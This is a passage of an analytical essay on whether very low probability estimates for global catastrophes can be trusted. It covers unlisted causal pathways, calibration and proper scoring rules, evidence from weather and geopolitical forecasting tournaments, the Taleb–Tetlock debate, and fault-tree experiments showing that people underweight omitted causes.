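# Very low probabilities for catastrophes whose causes cannot be listed in advance

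## The question, and how probability forecasts are judged

A global catastrophe, as forecasting researchers use the term, is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within about five years. Tamay (2018) asked about a similar event on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts. The question, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, covers a fall of that size during any five-year period. In August 2025 the combined forecast of 398 users was 35%. Probabilities for particular causes can be far lower. The essay *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* reproduces a list in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet will end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects in the next hundred years at about 1 in a million.

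Ord's asteroid estimate concerns one cause that astronomers understand well. A very low probability for the catastrophe as a whole is a much larger claim, because it covers every way a tenth of humanity might die, including ways nobody has thought of.

### The outcome and its pathways

Demographers could settle the question afterwards by counting the dead, whatever had killed them. The economist Ezra Karger gives the same threshold, the death of a tenth of the world's population within five years, in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger helped run a 2022 tournament that put such questions to specialists and to superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments with short-range questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the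 tournament.

A pathway is a particular chain of causes that leads to the outcome. For example, smoke from a nuclear war might fill the upper atmosphere and ruin harvests, and the resulting famine might cause most of the deaths. The definition of the outcome doesn't specify pathways, so a forecaster can understand the question perfectly without having a full list of them.

Using a base rate, meaning how often events of this kind have happened before, would avoid the need for a list of causes, but recorded history contains few such events, if any. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, it is unclear whether any past event would qualify, since the deaths from the Mongol conquests and the Black Death were spread over decades. Most assessors therefore think about pathways, and many replace the general question with a list of specific ways the catastrophe could happen, which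 psychologists call unpacking.

Engineers have made this step formal. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk as a set of triplets (*s*, *p*, *x*), where *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability and *x* the damage it would do. If the scenarios do not overlap, the probability of catastrophe is the sum of *p* over all scenarios with enough damage. Kaplan and Garrick also report the standard objection that the real list is infinite, so any written list leaves scenarios out. If the probabilities on a list are right and add up to 1 in a million, the catastrophe is at least that likely, but the list alone sets no upper limit. Their remedy is to add a residual category for all other causes, which then needs a probability of its own.

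Pathways can escape an estimate for three different reasons, and the remedies differ.

- The assessor knows the pathway but has no number for it. Anyone can name a war fought with biological weapons, and no one has a frequency for it.
- The assessor has missed the pathway but could find it with more time, more people or wider reading. Physicists of the 1950s knew that cities burn and that smoke blocks sunlight, yet researchers worked out what the smoke of a nuclear war might do to the climate only in the early 1980s.
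- The assessor could not find the pathway by any search open to them. Nobody in 1850 could have listed nuclear war, because nobody knew that atoms had nuclei.

Only the last two are unlisted pathways, in the sense that the assessor has not thought of them or written them down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes a similar distinction in its 2017 guidance on reactor risk. The guidance uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for doubt about contributors that a risk analysis leaves out, and it separates omissions the analysts know about from those they do not. If a plant's analysts know that they have no model of earthquake damage, for example, they can carry out a bounding analysis, in which they assume a deliberately pessimistic effect and check whether it would change the result. The guidance allows this only for known omissions and relies on other protections, such as safety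 margins, for unknown ones.

The same division applies to a low estimate for a global catastrophe. An assessor can put an upper limit on the probability of a known pathway and can search longer for pathways that could be found. Neither step helps with a pathway that the assessor could not find, so a low estimate has to rest on something other than the list of pathways.

Whether a cause can be found in advance depends on who is looking. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who would have said it was safe to reach into his mailbox, while the people who had put a rattlesnake in it would have said it was not.

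### Three neighbouring ideas

Discussions of unlisted pathways often run them together with Knightian uncertainty, black swans and fat tails. Each is a separate matter.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where one can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where one cannot. Kaplan and Garrick disagree with him about whether a number is legitimate in the second case. They say a probability expresses a state of confidence, and they define the scale with a lottery. Someone about to draw one of 1,000 numbered coupons has confidence 0.632 that the number will be 632 or less, and can use the same scale for an event that will happen once or never. When data are scarce, they argue, there is nothing else to use. This dispute is separate from whether an outcome's causes can be listed. Someone could doubt that any number fits a fully described pathway, such as a named government's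 decision to use a nuclear weapon, while the Metaculus users put a number on an outcome whose pathways are mostly unlisted.

The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" to mean a surprising event with very large effects. Whether an event is surprising depends on the audience, and the pathway to it may have been in print for years. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, place the COVID-19 pandemic nearer the white end of a scale from white to black swans, because microbiology textbooks had included warnings of such an event twenty years earlier. Conversely, an unlisted pathway may lead only to a minor accident.

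In a fat-tailed distribution, a few extreme values dominate the total, as with wealth but not body height. The term describes the sizes of events, whose causes may be well understood. A statistician can fit a curve to the death tolls of past disasters and estimate the chance of a larger one without having to list the possible causes. This works only if future disasters come from the same process as past ones, and a new kind of pathway to disaster would violate that assumption.

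### Calibration and discrimination

A forecast of 20% is compatible with the event happening or not happening, so a single result cannot show whether the forecast was good. Researchers therefore judge sets of forecasts, and they look for two qualities.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on five days and a 20% chance on five others. It rains on four of the 80% days and one of the 20% days. In the table, *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

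| Forecast of rain | Result | Days | *f* | Brier score, 2(1 − *f*)² | Logarithmic score, ln *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | rain | 4 | 0.8 | 0.08 | −0.22 |
| 80% | dry | 1 | 0.2 | 1.28 | −1.61 |
| 20% | rain | 1 | 0.2 | 1.28 | −1.61 |
| 20% | dry | 4 | 0.8 | 0.08 | −0.22 |
| Average over ten days | | | | 0.32 | −0.50 |

These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, since it rained on four of the five 80% days and one of the five 20% days. They also discriminate between wet and dry days. Someone who carries an umbrella only on the 80% days has it on four of the five wet days, a hit rate of 80%, and carries it needlessly on one of the five dry days, a false-alarm rate of 20%. A second forecaster who says 50% every day is also perfectly calibrated, since it rained on five of the ten days, but these forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

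Catching more of the events that happen means accepting more false alarms. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical curves that roughly match the skill found in earlier tournaments. To catch half of the events that happen, a superforecaster must accept false alarms on 16% of those that do not, and an ordinary forecaster on 31%. To catch 99%, the superforecaster must accept false alarms on 90% and the ordinary forecaster on 96%. The superforecaster's advantage is thus smallest for users who can tolerate almost no misses, which is how many people feel about catastrophes.

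Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe calibration as a joint property of forecasts and results. It therefore applies to the record of a person or method, not to a single forecast of a unique event. Directly checking the calibration of 1 in 10,000 forecasts would take many thousands of comparable cases.

### Two scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known. The meteorologist Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted one that would not tempt weather forecasters to say something other than what they thought. Brier's formula takes the difference between the forecast and the result (1 for what happened, 0 for what did not), squares it, adds up the squares over all possible results and averages over all occasions. For *n* yes-or-no questions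 this comes to

Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ 2(1 − *f*)²

with 0 for perfection and 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer every time. (Many later authors drop the factor of 2, which halves every score.) In the table the average is 0.32, against 0.50 for the forecaster who always says 50%. Brier's own example used ten real forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of those ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

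The logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, is

Logarithmic score = (1/*n*) × Σ ln *f*

where 0 is perfect and there is no lower limit.

Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. To prove this for the Brier score, let *q* be the probability the forecaster really believes and *p* the probability stated. The expected score is 2[*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²], which equals 2(*p* − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*). The choice of *p* affects only the first term, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

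Some rules that look sensible fail this test. If the reward were *f*, someone who believes an event has a 10% chance would expect a reward of 0.82 for saying 10% and 0.90 for saying zero. Forecasters would therefore maximize their expected reward by giving every unlikely event a probability of zero.

The two proper rules differ in how heavily they penalize errors in very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster believes 1 in 1,000 but says 1 in a million. The expected penalty is about 0.000002 under the Brier score, on a scale that runs to 2, and about 0.006 under the logarithmic score, which is small but not negligible. If the event happens, the Brier scores for the two numbers are 1.996 and 1.999996, while the logarithmic scores are −6.9 and −13.8. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend logarithmic rules for extreme risks for this reason,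 and point out that a forecaster who gives zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity and can never recover. If the event does not happen, both numbers score nearly perfectly under either rule, so a good score on catastrophes that have not occurred is very weak evidence for one small number over another.

Some scholars prefer a scoring rule that penalizes underestimating the probability of a catastrophe more than overestimating it, because they consider underestimation the worse mistake. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters should report what they believe, and that policymakers should weigh the two kinds of error afterwards. Their position seems better, because a reader cannot tell how much of a forecast reflects evidence if the forecaster has already adjusted it for caution.

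### How low is "very low"?

Karger and colleagues speak of micro-probabilities below 1%, which is a reasonable threshold for calling a probability very low. Small probabilities are easier to picture when compared with familiar dangers. In the online mathematics magazine Plus, David Spiegelhalter and Mike Pearson explain the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. A general anaesthetic carries about 10 micromorts. In Understanding Uncertainty's *Living dangerously*, Spiegelhalter puts a skydive at about 7 and a year of ordinary life for a man of his age at about 7,000. The table converts these figures, and its last column multiplies each probability by 800 million deaths, roughly a tenth of humanity.

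| Probability | Same risk in skydives | Same risk in ordinary life at Spiegelhalter's age | Average deaths if this is the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1,400 | 17 months | 8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 14 | 5 days | 80,000 |
| 1 in a million | one seventh of one | 75 minutes | 800 |

All three may pass as "very unlikely" in conversation, yet the highest is 10,000 times the lowest, and the effort worth putting into prevention differs by the same factor. A probability also needs a time period. A chance of 1 in 10,000 between now and 2100, spread evenly, is about 1 in 740,000 a year.

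Elicitation, or asking people for their probability estimates, requires care when the probabilities are very low. Karger and colleagues note that people give too much weight to a tiny probability when a question draws attention to it and otherwise tend to ignore it.

### The argument under test

The usual case for believing a very low number runs as follows.

1. Good forecasters are calibrated: over many questions with known answers, events have happened about as often as these forecasters said they would.
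2. Such forecasters, or a careful analysis of the pathways, give the catastrophe a very low probability.
3. Therefore that number deserves belief.

Premise 2 is not true of every catastrophe. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in the 2022 tournament the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and the median specialist gave 20%. Very low probabilities are more typical of forecasts for single causes and short periods.

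Even where premise 2 holds, the conclusion does not follow from the two premises alone. If the number comes from forecasters, they must be as well calibrated on a much rarer and different kind of event as they were on the questions that tested them. If it comes from an analysis, the analysis must be sound, and the pathways missing from its list must add little to the total probability. High estimates need the same kind of support. A specialist who says 20% has no record of forecasting catastrophes either, and a long list of frightening pathways does not show how likely any of them is.

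## Whether a good forecasting record extends to very small probabilities

A long enough record of forecasts with tiny probabilities would show whether good forecasters stay calibrated at that end of the scale. Without one, the argument also depends on the assumption that people who do well at 20% and 70% do well at 0.01%.

### How many forecasts a direct test takes

If an event has the same probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When it has never happened, the 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

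A forecaster therefore needs about 30,000 forecasts of that kind to support "at most 1 in 10,000", and none of the events can have happened. The last column of the table shows how long this would take at 100 independent questions a year.

| Trials with no event | 95% upper limit on the probability | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 | 4 months |
| 344 | about 1 in 115 | 3.4 years |
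| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 300 years |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 30,000 years |

Even these figures are optimistic. If the events really have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the forecaster should expect three in 30,000 trials and has only a 5% chance of seeing none. Three events would raise the upper limit to about 2.6 in 10,000, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster would probably fail the test.

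The 3/*n* rule also requires the trials to be independent, and forecasts about world affairs often aren't. Someone who gives each of 30 countries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a banking collapse has made 30 forecasts, but a single financial crisis could cause collapses in most of those countries. The 30 forecasts may therefore count as little more than one trial.

High estimates for a catastrophe are just as hard to check by waiting. The superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament was 9% by 2100, or about 0.12% a year if the risk is spread evenly. The upper limit on the yearly risk would fall below that rate only after some 2,500 years without a catastrophe. For the specialists' 20%, it would take about 1,000 years.

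### What a score can detect

A forecaster's average score is a poor guide to the accuracy of their very small probabilities. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty about small probabilities as well as large ones, but the reward is minute. Suppose the true probability is 1% and the forecaster says 0.1%. Under Brier's formula, the expected penalty for this error is 2(0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000162 (0.000081 on the halved version).

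*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports Brier scores from the forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Untrained individuals averaged 0.189 and superforecasters 0.093. That gap is hundreds of times the expected penalty for being wrong by a factor of ten about a 1% event, so a superforecaster could make this error on every rare event and still have an excellent score.

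The logarithmic rule is more sensitive. Its expected penalty for the same error is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats,

where a nat is simply the unit that goes with natural logarithms. In the earlier example of ten rain forecasts, the average logarithmic score was −0.50 and the average Brier score 0.32. The error costs nearly 3% of the first figure and about 0.05% of the second.

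Neither scoring rule makes up for the shortage of events. If the true probability is 1% on each of 100 independent questions, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. A forecaster who said 0.1% every time would then score better under either rule than one who correctly said 1%.

Fine distinctions matter in the range the tournaments covered. Mellers and colleagues describe a test in which researchers divided the probability scale into seven equal bands and rounded each superforecaster's number to the middle of its band. This worsened the superforecasters' average Brier score by 10.4%. The lowest band runs from 0 to about 14%, so a forecast of 1% becomes 7%. If 1% is correct, this rounding worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0075, more than 40 times as much as a forecast of 0.1% would. The test could therefore show whether superforecasters can tell a 1% event from a 7% event,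 but hardly whether they can tell a 1% event from a 0.1% event.

### Odds of 1,000 to 1 and beyond

*Knowing with Certainty* (1977) reports the classic laboratory experiments on extreme confidence. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common in the United States, and then what odds they would give that their answer was right.

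When people gave odds of 100 to 1 that their answers were right, 73% of those answers were right. When they gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, about 85 to 90% were right. A well-calibrated person giving odds of 10,000 to 1 would be wrong about once in 10,000 answers, but these people were wrong at least once in ten.

Misunderstanding of the odds scale does not seem to explain the result. In one repetition, participants first heard a 20-minute lecture on how odds relate to probabilities, but they still gave odds of 1,000 to 1 where about 5 to 1 would have matched their accuracy. In another, nearly all participants were willing to bet on their most confident answers at odds that would have lost them money overall.

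Between odds of 100 to 1 and odds of 1,000,000 to 1, the participants' stated chance of error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but their actual error rate fell only from 27% to about 10%. This does not show that every stated 1 in 10,000 really means 1 in 10, because the participants were answering general-knowledge questions without practice or feedback and were not selected for accuracy.

People can also err in the other direction, by overestimating small probabilities. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, accepts that experiments have repeatedly found this error when the experimenter shows people the odds and a single fixed payoff, but he doubts that the finding applies outside such games. Together, the two lines of research offer no standard correction for a very low probability estimate.

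### Weather forecasters

Weather forecasting is the most favourable case for the premise. The US National Weather Service has issued chances of rain nationwide since 1965. A forecaster states a probability, finds out within a day or so what happened, and repeats this thousands of times while the underlying physics stays the same. Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from US programmes, in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, that forecasters could state reliable probabilities for rain and for daily high and low temperatures.

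Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked about 169,000 forecasts issued over 14 months for 42 places in the United States. The company's forecasts for the next few days were well calibrated between 40% and 90%, but not below 30% or above 90%, and overall its forecasts overstated the chance of rain. Checking only the middle of the scale would therefore have made the rest of the forecasts look more reliable than they were.

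The 3/*n* rule is demanding even for a data set of that size. The company forecast each day's weather several times in advance, so 14 months at 42 places amount to only about 18,000 separate days of weather. Even if all of those days had been dry and independent, the upper limit on the chance of rain would have been about 1 in 6,000.

Forecasters can build up a record on rarer weather by covering a large area every day. Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher, in *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, assessed eight years of same-day outlooks for severe storms across the continental United States. Skill was greatest for severe winds and least for tornadoes, but the order reversed for the most violent events, so skill does not depend on rarity alone. Such an assessment is possible because the country offers many places and days on which a tornado might form, whereas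 someone estimating the probability of a global catastrophe has only one world and gets no feedback until the catastrophe happens.

### The intelligence tournaments

Forecasts of political and economic events are more relevant here than forecasts of rain. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, had five research teams compete at forecasting such events. The Good Judgment Project won. Each year it called the top 2% of its participants "superforecasters".

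*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years of the project. It compared the probability people gave to the outcome they thought most likely with how often such outcomes occurred. On average, people were 65.4% sure and were right 63.3% of the time. An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, and trained people working in teams were overconfident by only 0.7 percentage points. A review that Moore and colleagues cite had put overconfidence in earlier studies at 9%.

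This is strong evidence that the forecasts were well calibrated over most of the probability scale. In the last week before a question closed, their average Brier score was 0.14, close to the 0.13 for meteorologists forecasting the next day's rain.

The results were worse at the extremes. Outcomes that forecasters called 95% likely occurred 90% of the time, and outcomes they called certain occurred 84% of the time. Forecasters had to divide 100% among all the possible answers to a question, so calling one answer certain meant giving the others zero. They gave one answer 100% in about 38,600 forecasts, or 7.8% of the total. In roughly 6,200 of these (16%), an outcome they had given zero occurred, and the forecast would have scored minus infinity under a logarithmic rule.

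Several features of the data limit the conclusions that the 16% can support. The figure covers all participants, so superforecasters may have done better. Accuracy was poorest when people made extreme forecasts early in the life of a question, and Moore and colleagues suggest that some were gambling on an exceptionally good score. Many people also answered each question, so a modest number of surprising outcomes could account for thousands of wrong forecasts.

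IARPA wanted questions for its forecasting tournament that would separate good forecasters from bad ones, so it aimed for events with a chance of between 10% and 90%. Tetlock and colleagues give an example of a question that would have been too easy: whether more than 100 million people will die in a nuclear war tomorrow. The organisers thus deliberately left out the kind of event to which people want to assign very low probabilities.

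Low probabilities did appear in the tournaments, because forecasters could update their answers as often as they liked. A forecast might start at 40% and fall to 2% as the deadline approached and nothing had happened. Doing this well depends largely on following the news and noticing how little time is left. Assigning a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a type of event that has never occurred is a different task, because there may be no news to follow.

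The selection of questions also makes it unsafe to generalize from these failures to other risks. Experts had judged these questions to be hard, so a forecaster who said zero was contradicting an informed opinion that the event was possible. An astronomer who gives a very low probability to an asteroid impact can cite a catalogue of orbits, so the 16% is little evidence of how often such an astronomer would be wrong.

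Finally, 344 questions are too few to test very small probabilities. If every question had concerned a rare event and none had occurred, the record would have supported an upper limit of about 0.9% on the probability of such events. Better forecasters could not have lowered this limit, because it depends on the number of independent events.

AI forecasters have the same problem. An AI system can answer 30,000 questions far faster than a person can, but someone still has to find 30,000 independent rare events and wait to see whether they happen.

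The lowest forecasts from such systems can also be artificial, showing only the minimum that a builder set. Of the winning builders surveyed after the autumn 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters, 38% had set a minimum and maximum for their system's forecasts. Winners who did this tended to score better. Such limits make sense because a system that misreads one question and answers it with near-certainty can lose the points it gained over a season, while lowering a forecast from 2% to 0.1% adds almost nothing to its score if the event doesn't happen.

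Builders can also improve a forecasting system by recalibrating it, which means fitting a curve that maps its past probabilities to how often the predicted events happened. On yes-or-no questions in two Metaculus tournaments, this lowered the average Brier score by 0.016. At 1 in 10,000 there are almost no past outcomes to fit, so the curve there extrapolates from higher probabilities.

### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

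Nassim Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, a leader of the Good Judgment Project, have disagreed for years about how useful forecasting tournament records are to people who manage extreme risks. They began with a joint paper, *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013). It distinguishes "binaries", which pay a fixed amount if an event happens, from exposures whose gain or loss depends on the size of the event. They place most real-world exposures in the second group, which they consider much more vulnerable to black swans and model errors.

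Taleb's 2019 paper illustrates the difference with a trader who expects the market to rise but has bet on a fall. Suppose, for example, that there is a 90% chance that the market gains 1% and a 10% chance that it loses 20%. A rise is much more likely, but the average change is a loss of 1.1%, so the trader is right both to forecast a rise and to bet on a fall.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, express the point as a formula. Let *X* be the size of the loss, *K* a threshold, and *P*(*x*) the probability that the loss exceeds *x*. The average contribution of losses above the threshold is

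*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity.

A forecaster who is good at yes-or-no questions can estimate *P*(*K*), which gives the first term, *K* × *P*(*K*). The second term depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink beyond the threshold. In many fat-tailed distributions, *P*(*x*) falls in proportion to *x* to the power −α, and the total is *K* × *P*(*K*) × α/(α − 1). This is 1.5 times the first term if α is 3, and 7.7 times if α is 1.15. Two people who used these two values could agree exactly on the chance of a war that kills more than a million people and still differ fivefold on the average deaths from such wars. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and Taleb and colleagues argue that this is true of pandemics and wars.

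For anyone who has to decide how much protection to buy, this is a serious objection to relying on yes-or-no forecasts. It has less force against a probability of global catastrophe. The threshold there is a tenth of humanity and the ceiling is all of it, so the number of deaths can exceed the threshold by a factor of ten at most. Taleb treats losses with a remote ceiling as if they had none, but this ceiling is close. (It is much further away for people who also count the future generations that an extinction would prevent.)

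In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) grant that the chance of crossing a threshold can sometimes be forecast, with an error that shrinks quickly as observations accumulate. They object that frequencies in past data leave out extreme events that have not happened yet, which matter most in a fat-tailed domain. An error of 1 in 1,000 is harmless when the probability is 30%, but it is a thousand times as large as a probability of 1 in a million. For this reason they prefer extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest events on record. They call the use of forecasting tournaments to assess such risks a "masquerade".

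Taleb and colleagues add in the 2023 paper that a good record can hide exposure to rare disasters. They write that the hedge funds with the best records before 2008 were the most vulnerable in that year's crisis. Similarly, a forecaster who rounds every small probability down to zero will score slightly better than one who reports them honestly, until one of those events occurs.

Tetlock and colleagues reply that their programme was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that events would soon settle, not to measure extreme risks. On more than 400 such questions, the project's average Brier scores (lower is better) were 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups. They compare the critics to people who dismiss a 30% improvement in eyesight because it doesn't reveal predators miles away. They are right about this, but their reply also confirms that the tournament record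 is evidence about the questions in the tournaments, not about remote catastrophes.

They concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. No one had tested whether their selection and training could produce teams able to handle extreme risks, and neither side knew at what point the improvement would disappear. The concession is important because they have the most reason to claim that the skill carries over. It also follows from their methods, because the project found its best forecasters by their scores and trained people with feedback, and rare events provide too little of either.

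As an alternative to forecasting, Taleb and colleagues recommended in 2020 that society demand evidence of no harm where a process can multiply and threaten survival, as a pandemic can. They point out that someone who doubts the pilot's skill gets off the plane without waiting for more data. They also say that some claims of risk are frivolous and don't warrant this caution. In their strongest counter-argument, Tetlock and colleagues ask how anyone can recognise the frivolous claims without judging how likely they are. If no such judgement is possible, they argue, anyone with a frightening enough story can block any technology, and they give genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider as examples.

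The 2023 reply questions whether moving an estimate of conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would ever change a decision, and repeats that policy should depend on the whole distribution of losses. It does not say how improbable a story must be before it can be ignored. But even the critics' own examples rely on a tacit probability. Passengers board planes every day without being certain of the pilot. The Dutch build their dykes for extreme seas, as Taleb and colleagues recommend, but whoever chooses a dyke's height accepts some chance that the sea will exceed it.

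Tetlock and colleagues therefore seem right that precaution requires judgements of probability, but the available judgements may still be poor. To dismiss a story about a particle collider causing a catastrophe, a government has to distinguish a probability of 1 in a thousand from 1 in a billion, and no forecasting tournament with a few hundred questions can show who can do that.

They propose testing forecasters on likelier events that might give early warning of a disaster, such as a naval skirmish that could lead to a war between China and the United States. Questions about such events resolve often enough for forecasters to build up a record. They also ask what a prudent president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10%, and whether a good record would have made the briefers more persuasive. However,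 early-warning questions can be written only for pathways that someone has already thought of, since the warning signs of an unlisted pathway are unknown too.

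## Why people underrate the causes missing from a list

An assessor who cannot name a specific cause of catastrophe can still give a probability to the residual category, "all other causes". Psychologists have studied how well people do this, starting with the much simpler problem of why a car won't start.

### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied the branching diagrams that engineers use to organise the possible causes of a system failure. The tree for a car that fails to start had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Each branch listed more specific faults, such as corroded battery terminals. A seventh branch covered all other problems.

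*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the instructions and results. The three psychologists asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and to estimate how many of the delays each branch caused. The answers had to add up to 100. Of the students, 93 saw the full tree, 29 saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The psychologists warned all three groups that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities.

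Students who saw the full tree gave 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to all other problems. Students who saw the tree without the first three branches should therefore have given "all other problems" the sum of these shares, 46.8%, but they gave it 14.0%.

The table compares each group's answer with two benchmarks. The "forgotten" column shows the share "all other problems" would have received if the students had ignored the missing branches completely and scaled the remaining shares up to 100%. The "fully counted" column adds the missing branches' shares to "all other problems", as the students should have done.

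| Group | Branches removed | Forgotten | Actual answer | Fully counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The 29 students left almost no room in their answers for failures of the starting and ignition systems. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, also gave the residual category less than half of what it should have received, judging by the answers of 13 other mechanics who saw the full tree.

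Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students, but their figures suggest a larger difference. The mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to account fully for the missing branches, while the two student groups made 4% and 14% of it. The groups of mechanics were small, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by missing categories, though they still did not allow for them fully.

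A second experiment repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged a failure to start, from any cause, to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. This matters for catastrophe estimates because a short list of causes can lower the estimated probability of the outcome itself, as well as the share that people give to unlisted causes.

The experiments have two limits. First, the "fully counted" figures are other people's opinions, which nobody compared with breakdown records, so the experiments show that people's answers depend on the list but not which answers were correct. Second, the researchers removed major causes that every driver has heard of. A serious risk analysis is more likely to omit obscure causes, which may account for a much smaller share of the total. Even with the full tree, students gave 7.8% to all other problems and mechanics 6.0%,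 and the experiment didn't test whether those figures were too low. An assessor therefore can't apply a multiplier from the car experiment to the residual category for a global catastrophe.

### Why the missing causes received so little

The most obvious explanation is that people did not think of the missing causes. People judge something to be likely if examples come to mind easily, which psychologists call availability. Slovic and colleagues cite the geographer Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people living on flood plains struggled to imagine floods worse than those they had experienced. Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they prepared for.

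Ambiguous categories are another possible explanation. A student might think of a broken starter motor, find no branch for the starting system, and wrongly count the fault under "battery".

A third explanation is the tree's credibility. People may reasonably assume that whoever drew it included the main causes, and so expect the residual category to be small. If this explained the whole result, the students would have reasoned correctly but trusted an author who had deliberately misled them.

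Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. To test credibility, they varied how credible the cover story accompanying the tree was. Separately, to isolate availability, they observed which causes people could produce for themselves, and to measure ambiguity, they observed how people sorted causes into categories. Availability was a broad threat to likelihood estimates, and ambiguity made the estimates worse wherever a tree's designers had not eliminated it. Participants had clear ideas of what a credible fault tree should look like, but Russo and Kolzow could trace none of the underestimation to credibility.

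This matters for catastrophe estimates because the remedies differ. Clearer categories would solve only part of the problem, and a more trustworthy author would not solve it. Lists of global risks often have ambiguous categories. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI and used in a war could belong to three categories, and forecasters may disagree about where it goes.

People may also start by dividing the probability equally among the categories they see, then adjust too little. Someone who knows nothing about next week's weather might give Sunday a one in two chance of being the hottest day if they consider only whether it will be or not, or a one in seven chance if they consider each day separately. In the car experiment, an equal division gives each branch 14% of the failures when there are seven branches and 25% when there are four.

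*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* repeated a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich of people's tendency to divide probability equally among the categories they consider. The results supported the tendency for a weather question, were mixed for a sports question and did not support it for a business question. Equal division may therefore contribute to errors about residual categories, such as "all other causes", but it does not affect every judgement.

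### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation for such findings in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so they can give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event.

According to the theory, each description *A* has a level of support, *s*(*A*), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. If exactly one of *A* and *B* is true, the judged probability of *A* is

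*P*(*A*, *B*) = *s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)].

A description's support may reflect real statistics or only how easily an example comes to mind. Listing the possibilities a description covers usually raises its support, because the list either reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or draws their attention to ones they already knew.

*The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) illustrates this with murder. "Homicide" generally has no more support than "homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger", although the two descriptions cover the same deaths. The longer description in turn has no more support than the total for its two parts when people judge them separately. Rottenstreich and Tversky had added this second comparison to the theory, so that it covers both naming causes within one question and asking about each cause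 separately.

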